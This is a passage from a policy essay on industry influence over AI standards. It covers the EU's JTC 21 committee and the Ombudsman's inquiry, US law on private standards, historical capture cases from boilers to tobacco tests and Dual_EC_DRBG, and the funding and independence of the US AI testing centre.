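After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. Trade unions and consumer groups cannot start this procedure, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act for them. The Commission would also be reviewing a standard it had already approved.

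Finally, the Commission can fall back on writing common specifications itself. Representatives of the member states vote on the text. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the corresponding specifications, so they are a temporary substitute under the Act.

The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it valued the consensus between industry and society behind the standards, and that it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delays. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC therefore have some reason to doubt that the Commission would replace them, even when they are very late.

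The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested an AI benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 "avoids or answers inadequately". JTC 21 would continue to write standards on procedures and documentation, while the new institute would write more substantive ones. This could give the Commission the expertise to set a limit on error rates, for instance, but a public institute would still have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

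### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's supervision of the AI standards. It had already sent the Commission questions, met its officials and given them a legal paper by an outside lawyer. In May 2025 it had also asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2, which wrote EN 18286. It received no documents and did not ask the Commission to review its reply.

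The complaint drew on both court rulings. The group argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission must ensure that the process for making them is open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. It also asked for the minutes and working papers, a better balance of interests, and rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including on conflicts of interest.

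Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She sent the Commission 13 questions and a list of documents her staff wanted to inspect, including the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members. The first question concerned the Commission's earlier statement that it "is not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found that statement hard to reconcile with the Commission's duty of detailed monitoring.

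Anjinho also asked who would assess the standards and by what criteria, and whether the Commission would consider common specifications. Further questions covered the confidentiality rules, the number of members from industry and civil society, and whether there was an overriding public interest in knowing whom the members represented.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation about its responsibility was incomplete. It accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content.

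The Commission conceded much less on transparency in its reply. It argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the 2024 ruling did not apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. It also said that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it had to refuse access unless there was some other overriding public interest. It did not think the drafts' effect on fundamental rights created one, because it would check the final standards itself, governments and the Parliament could object to them, and anyone could comment during the public enquiry.

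The argument about citation is a fair reading of a ruling that concerned finished standards. The argument about commercial harm is stronger for a draft, which contains most of a text that CEN will later sell, than for a list of the experts' employers, which has no obvious market value. The Commission gave a different answer about the list, saying that it had no such list.

One weakness in the Commission's supervision is that it doesn't routinely know how many of JTC 21's experts work for companies that the standard will affect. Several officials can log in to the platform where the committee keeps its papers, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The Commission also regards those papers as held by CEN and CENELEC, which would put them outside the public's right of access, because that right covers only documents that an EU institution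 holds.

Anjinho pursued the matter in a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She thanked the Commission for its detailed answers and documents, but pointed out that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

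| Document | Public access | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cited in the Official Journal | On request to the Commission | The Court found an overriding public interest in 2024 |
| Draft at public enquiry | Through national bodies, some of which charge for copies | The Commission says the 2024 ruling does not apply |
| Working papers, agendas and minutes | None | The Court has not ruled; the Commission says it must protect commercial interests |
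| List of experts and their employers | None | The Court has not ruled; the Commission said it held no document showing employers |

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, which means a failure by an EU institution to act lawfully or follow good administrative practice. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviewed the substance of their standards, and it was working to increase civil society's participation.

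The European Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that transparency matters in all procedures for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open and suggested ways to do so, but these suggestions are not binding.

The decision supports the Commission's claim that it reviews the standards seriously. It reveals less about JTC 21 itself, because the Ombudsman can investigate EU institutions but not private associations. The decision also could not settle whether the public has a right to the minutes, because only the courts can do that. To get a ruling, someone would have to request the minutes, ask the Commission to reconsider its refusal and then sue.

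### Late standards and a new timetable

The Commission cannot force a standards committee to finish on time. Even with the faster procedures of October 2025, CEN-CENELEC aimed to have the AI standards available only by the last quarter of 2026. Under the original timetable, recruitment software companies would have had to comply with the law from August 2026, some months before they could use the standards.

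On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. They would have started to apply a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law made those dates fixed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of June, about a month before the recruitment rules were due to apply.

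The change delayed the rules for recruitment and similar uses by 16 months and the rules for AI inside regulated products by 12 months. This gave companies more time to prepare and means job applicants must wait longer for protection. CEN and CENELEC faced no comparable consequence for missing their deadlines, although the Commission had publicly urged them to work faster.

Fixed dates are better for accountability than the original proposal. Making the law wait for the standards would have given companies that wanted a delay a reason to slow the committee down. With a fixed date, a late standard mainly hurts companies that want the presumption of conformity, so they have a reason to help finish it. This incentive will weaken if companies expect the EU to postpone the rules again.

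The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the risk management standard appears on 30 March 2027, the date forecast in its catalogue entry, and the Commission again takes about three months, it would cite the standard around the end of June. Recruitment software companies would then have about five months to adapt before the rules apply.

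The EU is also revising the system as a whole, and by early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) gives several reasons for a revision, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, the spread of common specifications and the difficulty of keeping up with software. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and welcomed the proposal.

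According to Adach, the proposal covers common specifications, access to standards, and new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. It also provides for a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence on European standardisation. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the 2012 regulation remains in force. A legal duty to publish experts' affiliations would be more dependable than the Ombudsman's encouragement, since CEN and CENELEC would have to comply, but it would probably come too late for much of the first set of AI standards.

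### How American law handles private standards

American law also lets private bodies write rules that the government then uses. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tells federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" instead of writing their own, unless this would be impractical or conflict with other law. An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable private one exists must explain its decision to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the president's executive office.

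OMB's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, explains which bodies qualify. They must be open, balance the interests involved, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus. Balance means that a broad range of parties participate meaningfully and no single interest dominates. The WTO's six principles contain no rule against domination by one industry. However, the circular says it creates no new grounds for going to court, so the agencies have to apply the test themselves, and a consumer group can't sue under it when companies dominate a committee.

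A private standard becomes binding when an agency incorporates it into a regulation. The agency normally has to publish its proposal and respond to important public comments, so people who had no part in drafting the standard can still object to it. A court can overturn the agency's decision if it is arbitrary. Only the edition named in the regulation becomes law, so the private body can't change people's legal duties by revising its text.

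Public.Resource.Org has also fought over access in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that, under copyright law, it was fair use for the group to post standards that agencies had incorporated into law. The American ruling lets a non-profit republish the text and the European one obliges a public institution to provide it, but neither gives access to committee minutes.

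The US Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed large coal producers and miners to set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected especially to giving some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

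The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission uses a private company to help calculate how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for communications services. The Court allowed this because the company advises the agency, which makes the decisions.

These cases suggest that Congress could let AI companies draft safety rules if a public agency had real power to reject or change them. A law that required every developer to follow whatever rules an association of the largest developers set would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. This is still mostly hypothetical for AI, because Congress has not passed a general law comparable to the EU's AI Act.

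American and European judges thus arrived by different routes at a similar requirement, that a public authority must make the final decision. In both sets of cases, the judges looked mainly at the authority's legal powers, so an agency could meet the requirement and still lack the staff to question what an industry committee sends it.

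## What has industry control done to standards in other fields?

Outsiders cannot read JTC 21's minutes, but lawsuits and leaks have made public the files of several older standards bodies. These files show in much more detail how a company or government agency can distort a standard, often without breaking the rules.

### Answering your own question

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers. The code is advisory, but 46 states had adopted it, according to the US Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The code requires a device that shuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible point of the gauge, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 its new competitor, Hydrolevel, which sold a device with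 a time delay, won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for an insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler. They helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, worded to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

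ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as they did with all such inquiries. The committee's procedures let a chairman answer alone if he treated the reply as "unofficial", so Hardin answered a letter he had helped to write. He replied that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level, and an ASME employee signed the reply without checking it. The reasoning was poor, since a manufacturer could mount the device high enough to stop the fuel in time despite the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

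Hydrolevel heard about the reply from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 the committee wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but also confirmed the intent of Hardin's letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. ASME opened an investigation after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974 and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the original letter, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975.

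Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value. The companies behind James and Hardin settled for $800,000 in total. ASME did not settle, and the Supreme Court held it liable under competition law for what its volunteers had done in its name. The Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive not to look into what its volunteers were doing. By then, ASME had begun to publish its answers to inquiries so that other engineers could spot bad ones.

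The case also produced unusually direct evidence of intent. In a 1973 memo, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because he was good at getting code-writing committees to "legislate" for the company's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with a market share of over 70%. The figure may be a boast, but the memo meets one of Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture by showing that the industry meant to shift the rules.

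### Filling the room

A company without a useful seat on a committee can try to change who votes. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code. In 1980 the association considered whether the code should allow plastic tubing, as well as steel, for electrical wires. A specialist panel had approved the plastic, but a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting could make the final decision, and people could join just before the meeting.

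Steel companies and their sales agents recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code, according to the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). They spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, supplied 155 of the recruits, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote, and none of them spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed if five of the recruits had not voted.

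All this happened in front of the other members. Indian Head, which made the plastic tubing, appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued. A jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which American competition law triples.

Allied argued that it had only lobbied a kind of legislature, as any citizen may. The Court disagreed, because the association was private and some of its decision-makers had money at stake. Obeying the association's rules did not protect Allied either, because a standards body's rules must themselves prevent interested members from biasing the result. Companies can still argue their case. In their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had told the appeals court that a company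 would not generally violate competition law by presenting accurate evidence about a rival product's dangers.

The steel companies corrupted the vote, but a fair vote might also have restricted the plastic. Scientists had reason to worry that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied sincerely believed, at least in part, that it was unsafe. The 1984 code allowed it only in buildings of fewer than three storeys.

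A similar dispute reached ISO in 2007 over Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft Office's file format. The rival OpenDocument format was already an international standard, which gave it an advantage with governments that wanted their documents in a standard format. Ecma, an industry association, submitted OOXML to ISO and the IEC for fast-track approval, and national bodies had until 2 September to vote.

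In Sweden, organisations could pay a fee to join the national body's committee and vote. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reported that 23 had joined as late as the day before the vote. The committee supported OOXML by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). It then emerged that a Microsoft employee had emailed two business partners, asking them to take part and mentioning marketing support.

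Microsoft's *Open XML*, a blog post by the company's director of standards, said that the employee had broken company policy and withdrawn the offer within hours, and that the email had not affected the vote. It added that IBM had called many of the same firms to ask them to vote no, that Google had also joined late, and that late joining was "completely within the rules". Allied had made much the same defence. The Swedish body nevertheless annulled the vote and abstained. It gave a procedural reason, and *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reported that one company had voted twice.

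Edge also reported that eleven countries had switched to participating membership at the last minute. Their votes therefore counted towards the two-thirds majority that a draft needs. OOXML still failed, because just over the permitted quarter of votes were against it. *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (2007) reproduces a press release in which Microsoft put support at 74%. Some countries changed their votes after a meeting to revise the text, and OOXML passed in the spring of 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

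*OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007), by the lawyer and OOXML critic Andrew Updegrove, describes how new members delayed other work in SC 34, the committee for document formats. Eleven participating members had joined before the OOXML vote. Ballots counted only if at least half of the participating members responded, and none met that threshold in the weeks after the vote because most of the newcomers didn't vote on unrelated standards. A reader objected that two of the three failed ballots would also have failed under the old membership. Updegrove's follow-up, *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due*, shows that countries on both sides of the OOXML dispute had stopped voting.

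The evidence is weaker than in *Allied Tube*, where the company admitted a conspiracy. For most countries, the only evidence is when they upgraded and how they voted, which suggests that somebody encouraged them but doesn't prove who did.

### Supplying the test

Tobacco companies influenced ISO's cigarette tests for decades by supplying the test method, without filling meetings with their own representatives. In the standard test, a machine takes a small puff once a minute and a laboratory measures the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in the smoke. Most filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, but smokers cover them with their lips and fingers.

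Tobacco in Australia's *Measuring emissions and exposure to tobacco products* describes a more intense test than the ISO method, with the filter holes blocked and larger, more frequent puffs. When laboratories in Canada tried it on a range of brands, they measured more than twice as much nicotine on average. The Dutch campaign site TabakNee says in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) that cigarettes in actual use emit two to three times as much of all three substances as the ISO method indicates.

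The ISO method came from CORESTA, a research association dominated by tobacco companies. After American lawsuits in the 1990s, the companies had to release internal papers. In one of them, a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee estimated that about 80% of ISO's tobacco committee came from the industry, and advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA before having ISO endorse it. The committee's chair had worked for Imperial Tobacco, and people in the industry credited him with inventing a type of ventilated filter.

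Another Philip Morris memo from 1993 describes how a small change in the test method brought Marlboro cigarettes under the limit of 15 milligrams of tar per cigarette that European law was about to impose. The company had foreseen the limit in 1988 and made harmonising the world's various test methods part of its strategy. The resulting ISO method lowered readings by about one milligram. Marlboro cigarettes in Europe had measured about 15.5 milligrams and now measured about 14.5, without any change to the cigarettes.

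As its defenders say, the ISO method compares brands under identical conditions and was not designed to measure what a person inhales. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar machine test with the same weakness in 1967, so industry control better explains why the ISO method lasted than why it was chosen. But the companies used the low readings to sell cigarettes as "light", and legislators used them as health limits.

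Competition between the companies did correct one error. In the 1980s Philip Morris objected to Barclay, a cigarette made by its rival British American Tobacco. Barclay's unusual filter gave a reading of one milligram of tar on the machine, but about five with its air channels blocked. The two companies fought over it at ISO meetings for several years, and in 1989 they agreed to develop a new method for such filters that would leave the readings for conventional cigarettes unchanged. No company had a reason to challenge the flaw that helped them all.

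CORESTA has since supplied the starting point for ISO's first standard on e-cigarettes. Tobacco Reporter's *Apples to apples* (2019) reported that the project leader was a British American Tobacco scientist with 14 years of experience in ISO work. He was presumably well qualified, and an industry can keep such posts within the rules by putting forward qualified people.

Outsiders find it hard to change a test method once a law refers to it. In 2018 a Dutch foundation, Youth Smoking Prevention, asked the authorities to enforce the EU's cigarette emission limits using a more realistic test. A Rotterdam court largely agreed in 2022. The judges said that until the Commission came up with a suitable method, there was "no guarantee" that the cigarettes on sale complied with EU law (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

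The EU's highest court took a different view on 21 April 2026. According to its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) that the foundation must have free access to the ISO standards that the law refers to, at the EU's expense. But because the foundation had seen the standards, it could not rely on any other method. The ruling extends the right to read standards that the Court recognised in 2024, but it does not help a reader who thinks the standard is wrong. Changing the method is now a matter for EU legislation.

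### A spy agency's random numbers

Government agencies, like companies, can distort a standard to serve their own interests. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, published four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which had a conflict of interest because it both protects the American government's communications and breaks into other people's.

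The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but it can't feasibly work backwards to find the number. At each step the generator takes a secret number r, uses rQ to produce its output, and uses rP to produce its next secret state. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can reconstruct rQ from the output, multiply it by d to get rP, and so learn the next secret state and predict everything that follows. (The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.)

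NIST published values for P and Q without showing how the NSA had chosen them. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possible back door at a conference in 2007, but NIST kept the method. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. The NSA had also pushed the method through ISO, where, according to an internal memo, the agency became "the sole editor".

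NIST then advised people to stop using the method and dropped it from the final revision in 2015. Nobody has published d, so the case that the back door was deliberate rests on the leaked documents. But the danger was real. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software, and researchers found that the intruders had changed the value of Q.

NIST also asked a panel of outside experts to review its work. In 2014 the panel advised it to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. Two years later NIST published a formal process for cryptographic standards, with transparency, openness and balance among its principles. It still consults the NSA, as the law requires. The panel's advice to hire addressed a shortage of experts, a problem JTC 21 also has.

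### Boilers and wiring

The boiler code that McDonnell & Miller abused is also one of the best examples of an industry-written standard that worked. By common estimates, more than a thousand boilers a year exploded in the United States in the early twentieth century. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts and then Ohio passed their own boiler rules, and manufacturers began to worry that they would have to build a different boiler for every state.

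The committee that ASME appointed in 1911 to write a boiler code included boiler and steel makers, but also an insurer and two professors. In the decades after the code was published, explosions became much rarer even though boilers ran at higher pressures. Better steel and the spread of electric motors contributed to the decline along with the code.

ASME could not have achieved this alone, because it had no power to enforce the code. States wrote it into law, and state and insurance company inspectors examined the boilers. Hartford Steam Boiler had been inspecting the boilers it insured since the 1860s and had to pay when one blew up, which gave it a strong interest in safety. But Hardin's conduct in the Hydrolevel affair shows that an insurer's employee is not always impartial.

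Electrical safety standards had similar support. The US Supreme Court described how testing laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories would normally not list a product that failed the National Electrical Code, many inspectors and contractors would not use it, and many insurers would not cover a building that departed from the code. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, which is a conflict of interest. But its label is worth paying for only as long as insurers and inspectors trust it, so the laboratory could also lose business by being lenient.

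*Standards and anti competitive behavior the hydrolevel case* (2011), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, argues that engineers can ethically help write standards that affect their employers, provided the committee balances the interested parties, everyone discloses their interests and all of them act in good faith. The electrical code's panels came fairly close to that balance, with seats for a trade union, builders, hospitals and testing laboratories. This did not help Indian Head, because whoever attended the meeting made the final decision.

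### Which conditions hold for AI?

We cannot tell from these cases how often industry control harms standards. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about its boiler code alone, according to the dissenting judges in *Hydrolevel*, and the government counted 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations in its *Allied Tube* brief. People remember scandals, which makes abuse look more common than it is. But Hydrolevel and Indian Head were businesses that could point to lost sales and hire lawyers. Abuses that hurt only the public may be less likely to come to light, and the tobacco papers emerged because of lawsuits about smoking, not standards.

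Industry wrote much of the text in all the commercial cases, so its presence on the committee doesn't explain why some outcomes were good and others bad, whereas the circumstances around the committee differed much more.

| Condition | Boilers and wiring | Cigarette tests | AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice failures and can trace them | Yes, explosions and fires | Poorly, since disease takes decades | For some cyberattacks and accidents; rarely for unfair decisions |
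| Somebody with influence pays for failures | Insurers | Nobody on the committee | Some business customers; few insurers so far |
| Independent inspectors check the product | Yes | Yes, but with the industry's method | Only for some products before sale |
| Outsiders can test the product themselves | Yes | Yes | Public chatbots, but seldom recruitment software |

Insurance is the least developed of these supports. Boiler insurers could base prices on long experience of explosions, but AI insurers have little comparable data. Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability are due to cover software. They apply to death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not to discrimination, so a job applicant rejected for a discriminatory reason would have to bring a claim under equality law.

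Inspection is also weaker for AI. Under the AI Act, a company that sells recruitment software assesses its own product before putting it on the market. National authorities can check the software later, but that is closer to investigating a boiler after a complaint than to inspecting every boiler before use.

Protection against packed votes is somewhat better. A European standard needs support from many countries, so nobody can win by packing a single committee. But companies can still join several national committees shortly before a decision, as they did in the OOXML vote. JTC 21's secrecy makes its other safeguards hard to judge. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method, and ASME's reform after Hydrolevel consisted largely of publishing its answers to questions about its codes.

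The effect of industry control therefore probably varies among AI standards. A bank loses money when a system it bought proves unreliable or insecure, so it has a reason to press for a strict standard, much as boiler insurers did. A recruiter may lose nothing when its software wrongly rejects qualified women. The seller and the recruiter can then both prefer a lenient test, as the tobacco companies did, and competition between sellers won't make it stricter.

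Standards for the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models fit neither pattern well. A catastrophe would be visible, but engineers improved boilers by learning from thousands of explosions, which would be an unacceptable way to improve a test for biological weapons risk. Such a standard would have to be good before the first failure, without the evidence that helped the boiler committee. The losses from a failure would also be too large for an ordinary insurer to cover.

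## Who controls the US government's AI testing centre?

In the United States, the centre at NIST does much of the testing of AI models for the most dangerous capabilities. It depends on AI companies for models, on Congress for money and on the White House for direction. The White House used its power most visibly in 2026, when, according to press reports, it removed a new director after four days and administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews. There is no public evidence that anyone made the centre change a result, but the halt in publication makes such evidence harder to find.

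### An office without a statute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute. The department placed it inside NIST, which does not regulate companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, describes the institute's job as developing tests and guidelines that would help "accelerate safe AI innovation". Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser at the White House.

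President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Kelly left a few weeks later. The institute survived, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI that June. He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would now be industry's main contact in the government and also assess foreign AI systems.

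The centre's mission changed less than its tone. It still tested models for dangerous capabilities. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a comment from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The next renaming, to CAISSI, changed even less. NIST's current list of tasks for the centre is almost word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

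No statute sets out the centre's duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026. A Commerce Secretary can therefore rewrite its mission with a press release, as Lutnick did. The Commerce Department chooses the centre's director without a Senate vote, whereas the president nominates the director of NIST and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The centre's director has no fixed term, and no law guarantees that the centre may publish its findings.

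### What Congress pays for

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The two comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

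If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. A centre that size can't test every important model thoroughly, and it has good reason to accept whatever help companies offer.

Some members of Congress want to give the centre more money and a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would write the centre's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, supporters wanted to authorise more, but a procedural rule kept them within a ceiling the Appropriations Committee had set. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and put the centre in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

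The smaller bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some legislators had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding faults in American products. But moving the centre would not by itself protect it from the White House, since the president chooses the head of every department.

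Congress could protect the centre's independence more directly by requiring it to publish its results, with exceptions for dangerous details. So far, members of Congress have mostly written letters, which the administration can ignore much more easily than a condition in a spending law. In October 2026, for example, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

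### What companies provide

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, promising the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had updated theirs by then, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

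According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the centre a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that normally refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous may still have the knowledge, and a user might find a way around the refusal. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models.

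Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement specifies how long before a release the centre gets access, or whether a company can stop it from publishing. The agreements don't rule out publication altogether, since in late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The Commerce Department took the May announcement of the agreements off its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The old link later led to the centre's home page. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

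Because the agreements are voluntary, a company that disliked a report could refuse to hand over its next model. The centre might therefore soften its criticism without anyone asking it to. But refusing would also be risky for the company, since the same government buys AI systems and can restrict their export. OpenAI called for a stronger centre in June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. OpenAI may value competent testing, or it may prefer a federal office with no enforcement powers to a regulator, or both.

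Companies also have a more open route to NIST through a consortium that the department launched in February 2024. Its more than 200 initial members included the leading AI developers, universities and non-profit groups. Members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise to working groups on subjects such as testing and risk management. They can influence NIST's guidance by supplying ideas and data, but they have no vote on the text, unlike the national bodies in CEN.

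The consortium also showed an early sign of political direction. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that a revised agreement for its members had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". The revision changed what the government asked researchers to study, but it is not evidence that anyone altered any study's results.

People also move between the centre and the companies. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the institute. The centre takes guest researchers and works with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Federal ethics law limits some of the resulting conflicts of interest.

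### The dispute over effective altruism

Critics have suspected the effective altruism movement, as well as companies, of capturing the centre. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. One of its largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

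*Politico* reported in late 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organisation whose staff had helped draft Biden's executive order. That December, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new institute. RAND was reportedly a likely recipient. The legislators complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose whom to fund, and that AI safety researchers often cited one another without facing criticism from other experts. NIST said it had made no decisions and was considering a competitive process.

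A second dispute concerned Christiano's appointment. In March 2024 *VentureBeat* reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity, and complained that the department was rushing him through without the usual hiring process. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced his appointment the next month. His technical qualifications were strong, since he had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that became famous through ChatGPT.

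The critics had reasonable grounds to ask for open competitions and normal hiring. Their evidence of capture was much weaker and would not have met Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. They showed that people with similar beliefs had money and access, but not that the institute had designed a test differently because of them.

Later events also make it less likely that the movement imposed its priorities on the institute. Many effective altruists want governments to concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps make biological weapons. The Trump administration had no evident sympathy for the movement, yet it kept those risks on the centre's list of tasks. National security officials had their own reasons to worry about those risks. Christiano was still at the centre in July 2026, so the staff may explain some of the continuity.

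The funder, too, had some ties to the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Christiano and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, were among the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. Matheny left it in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he joined the institute. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which covers the centre and discloses this funding.

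### Two directors in four months

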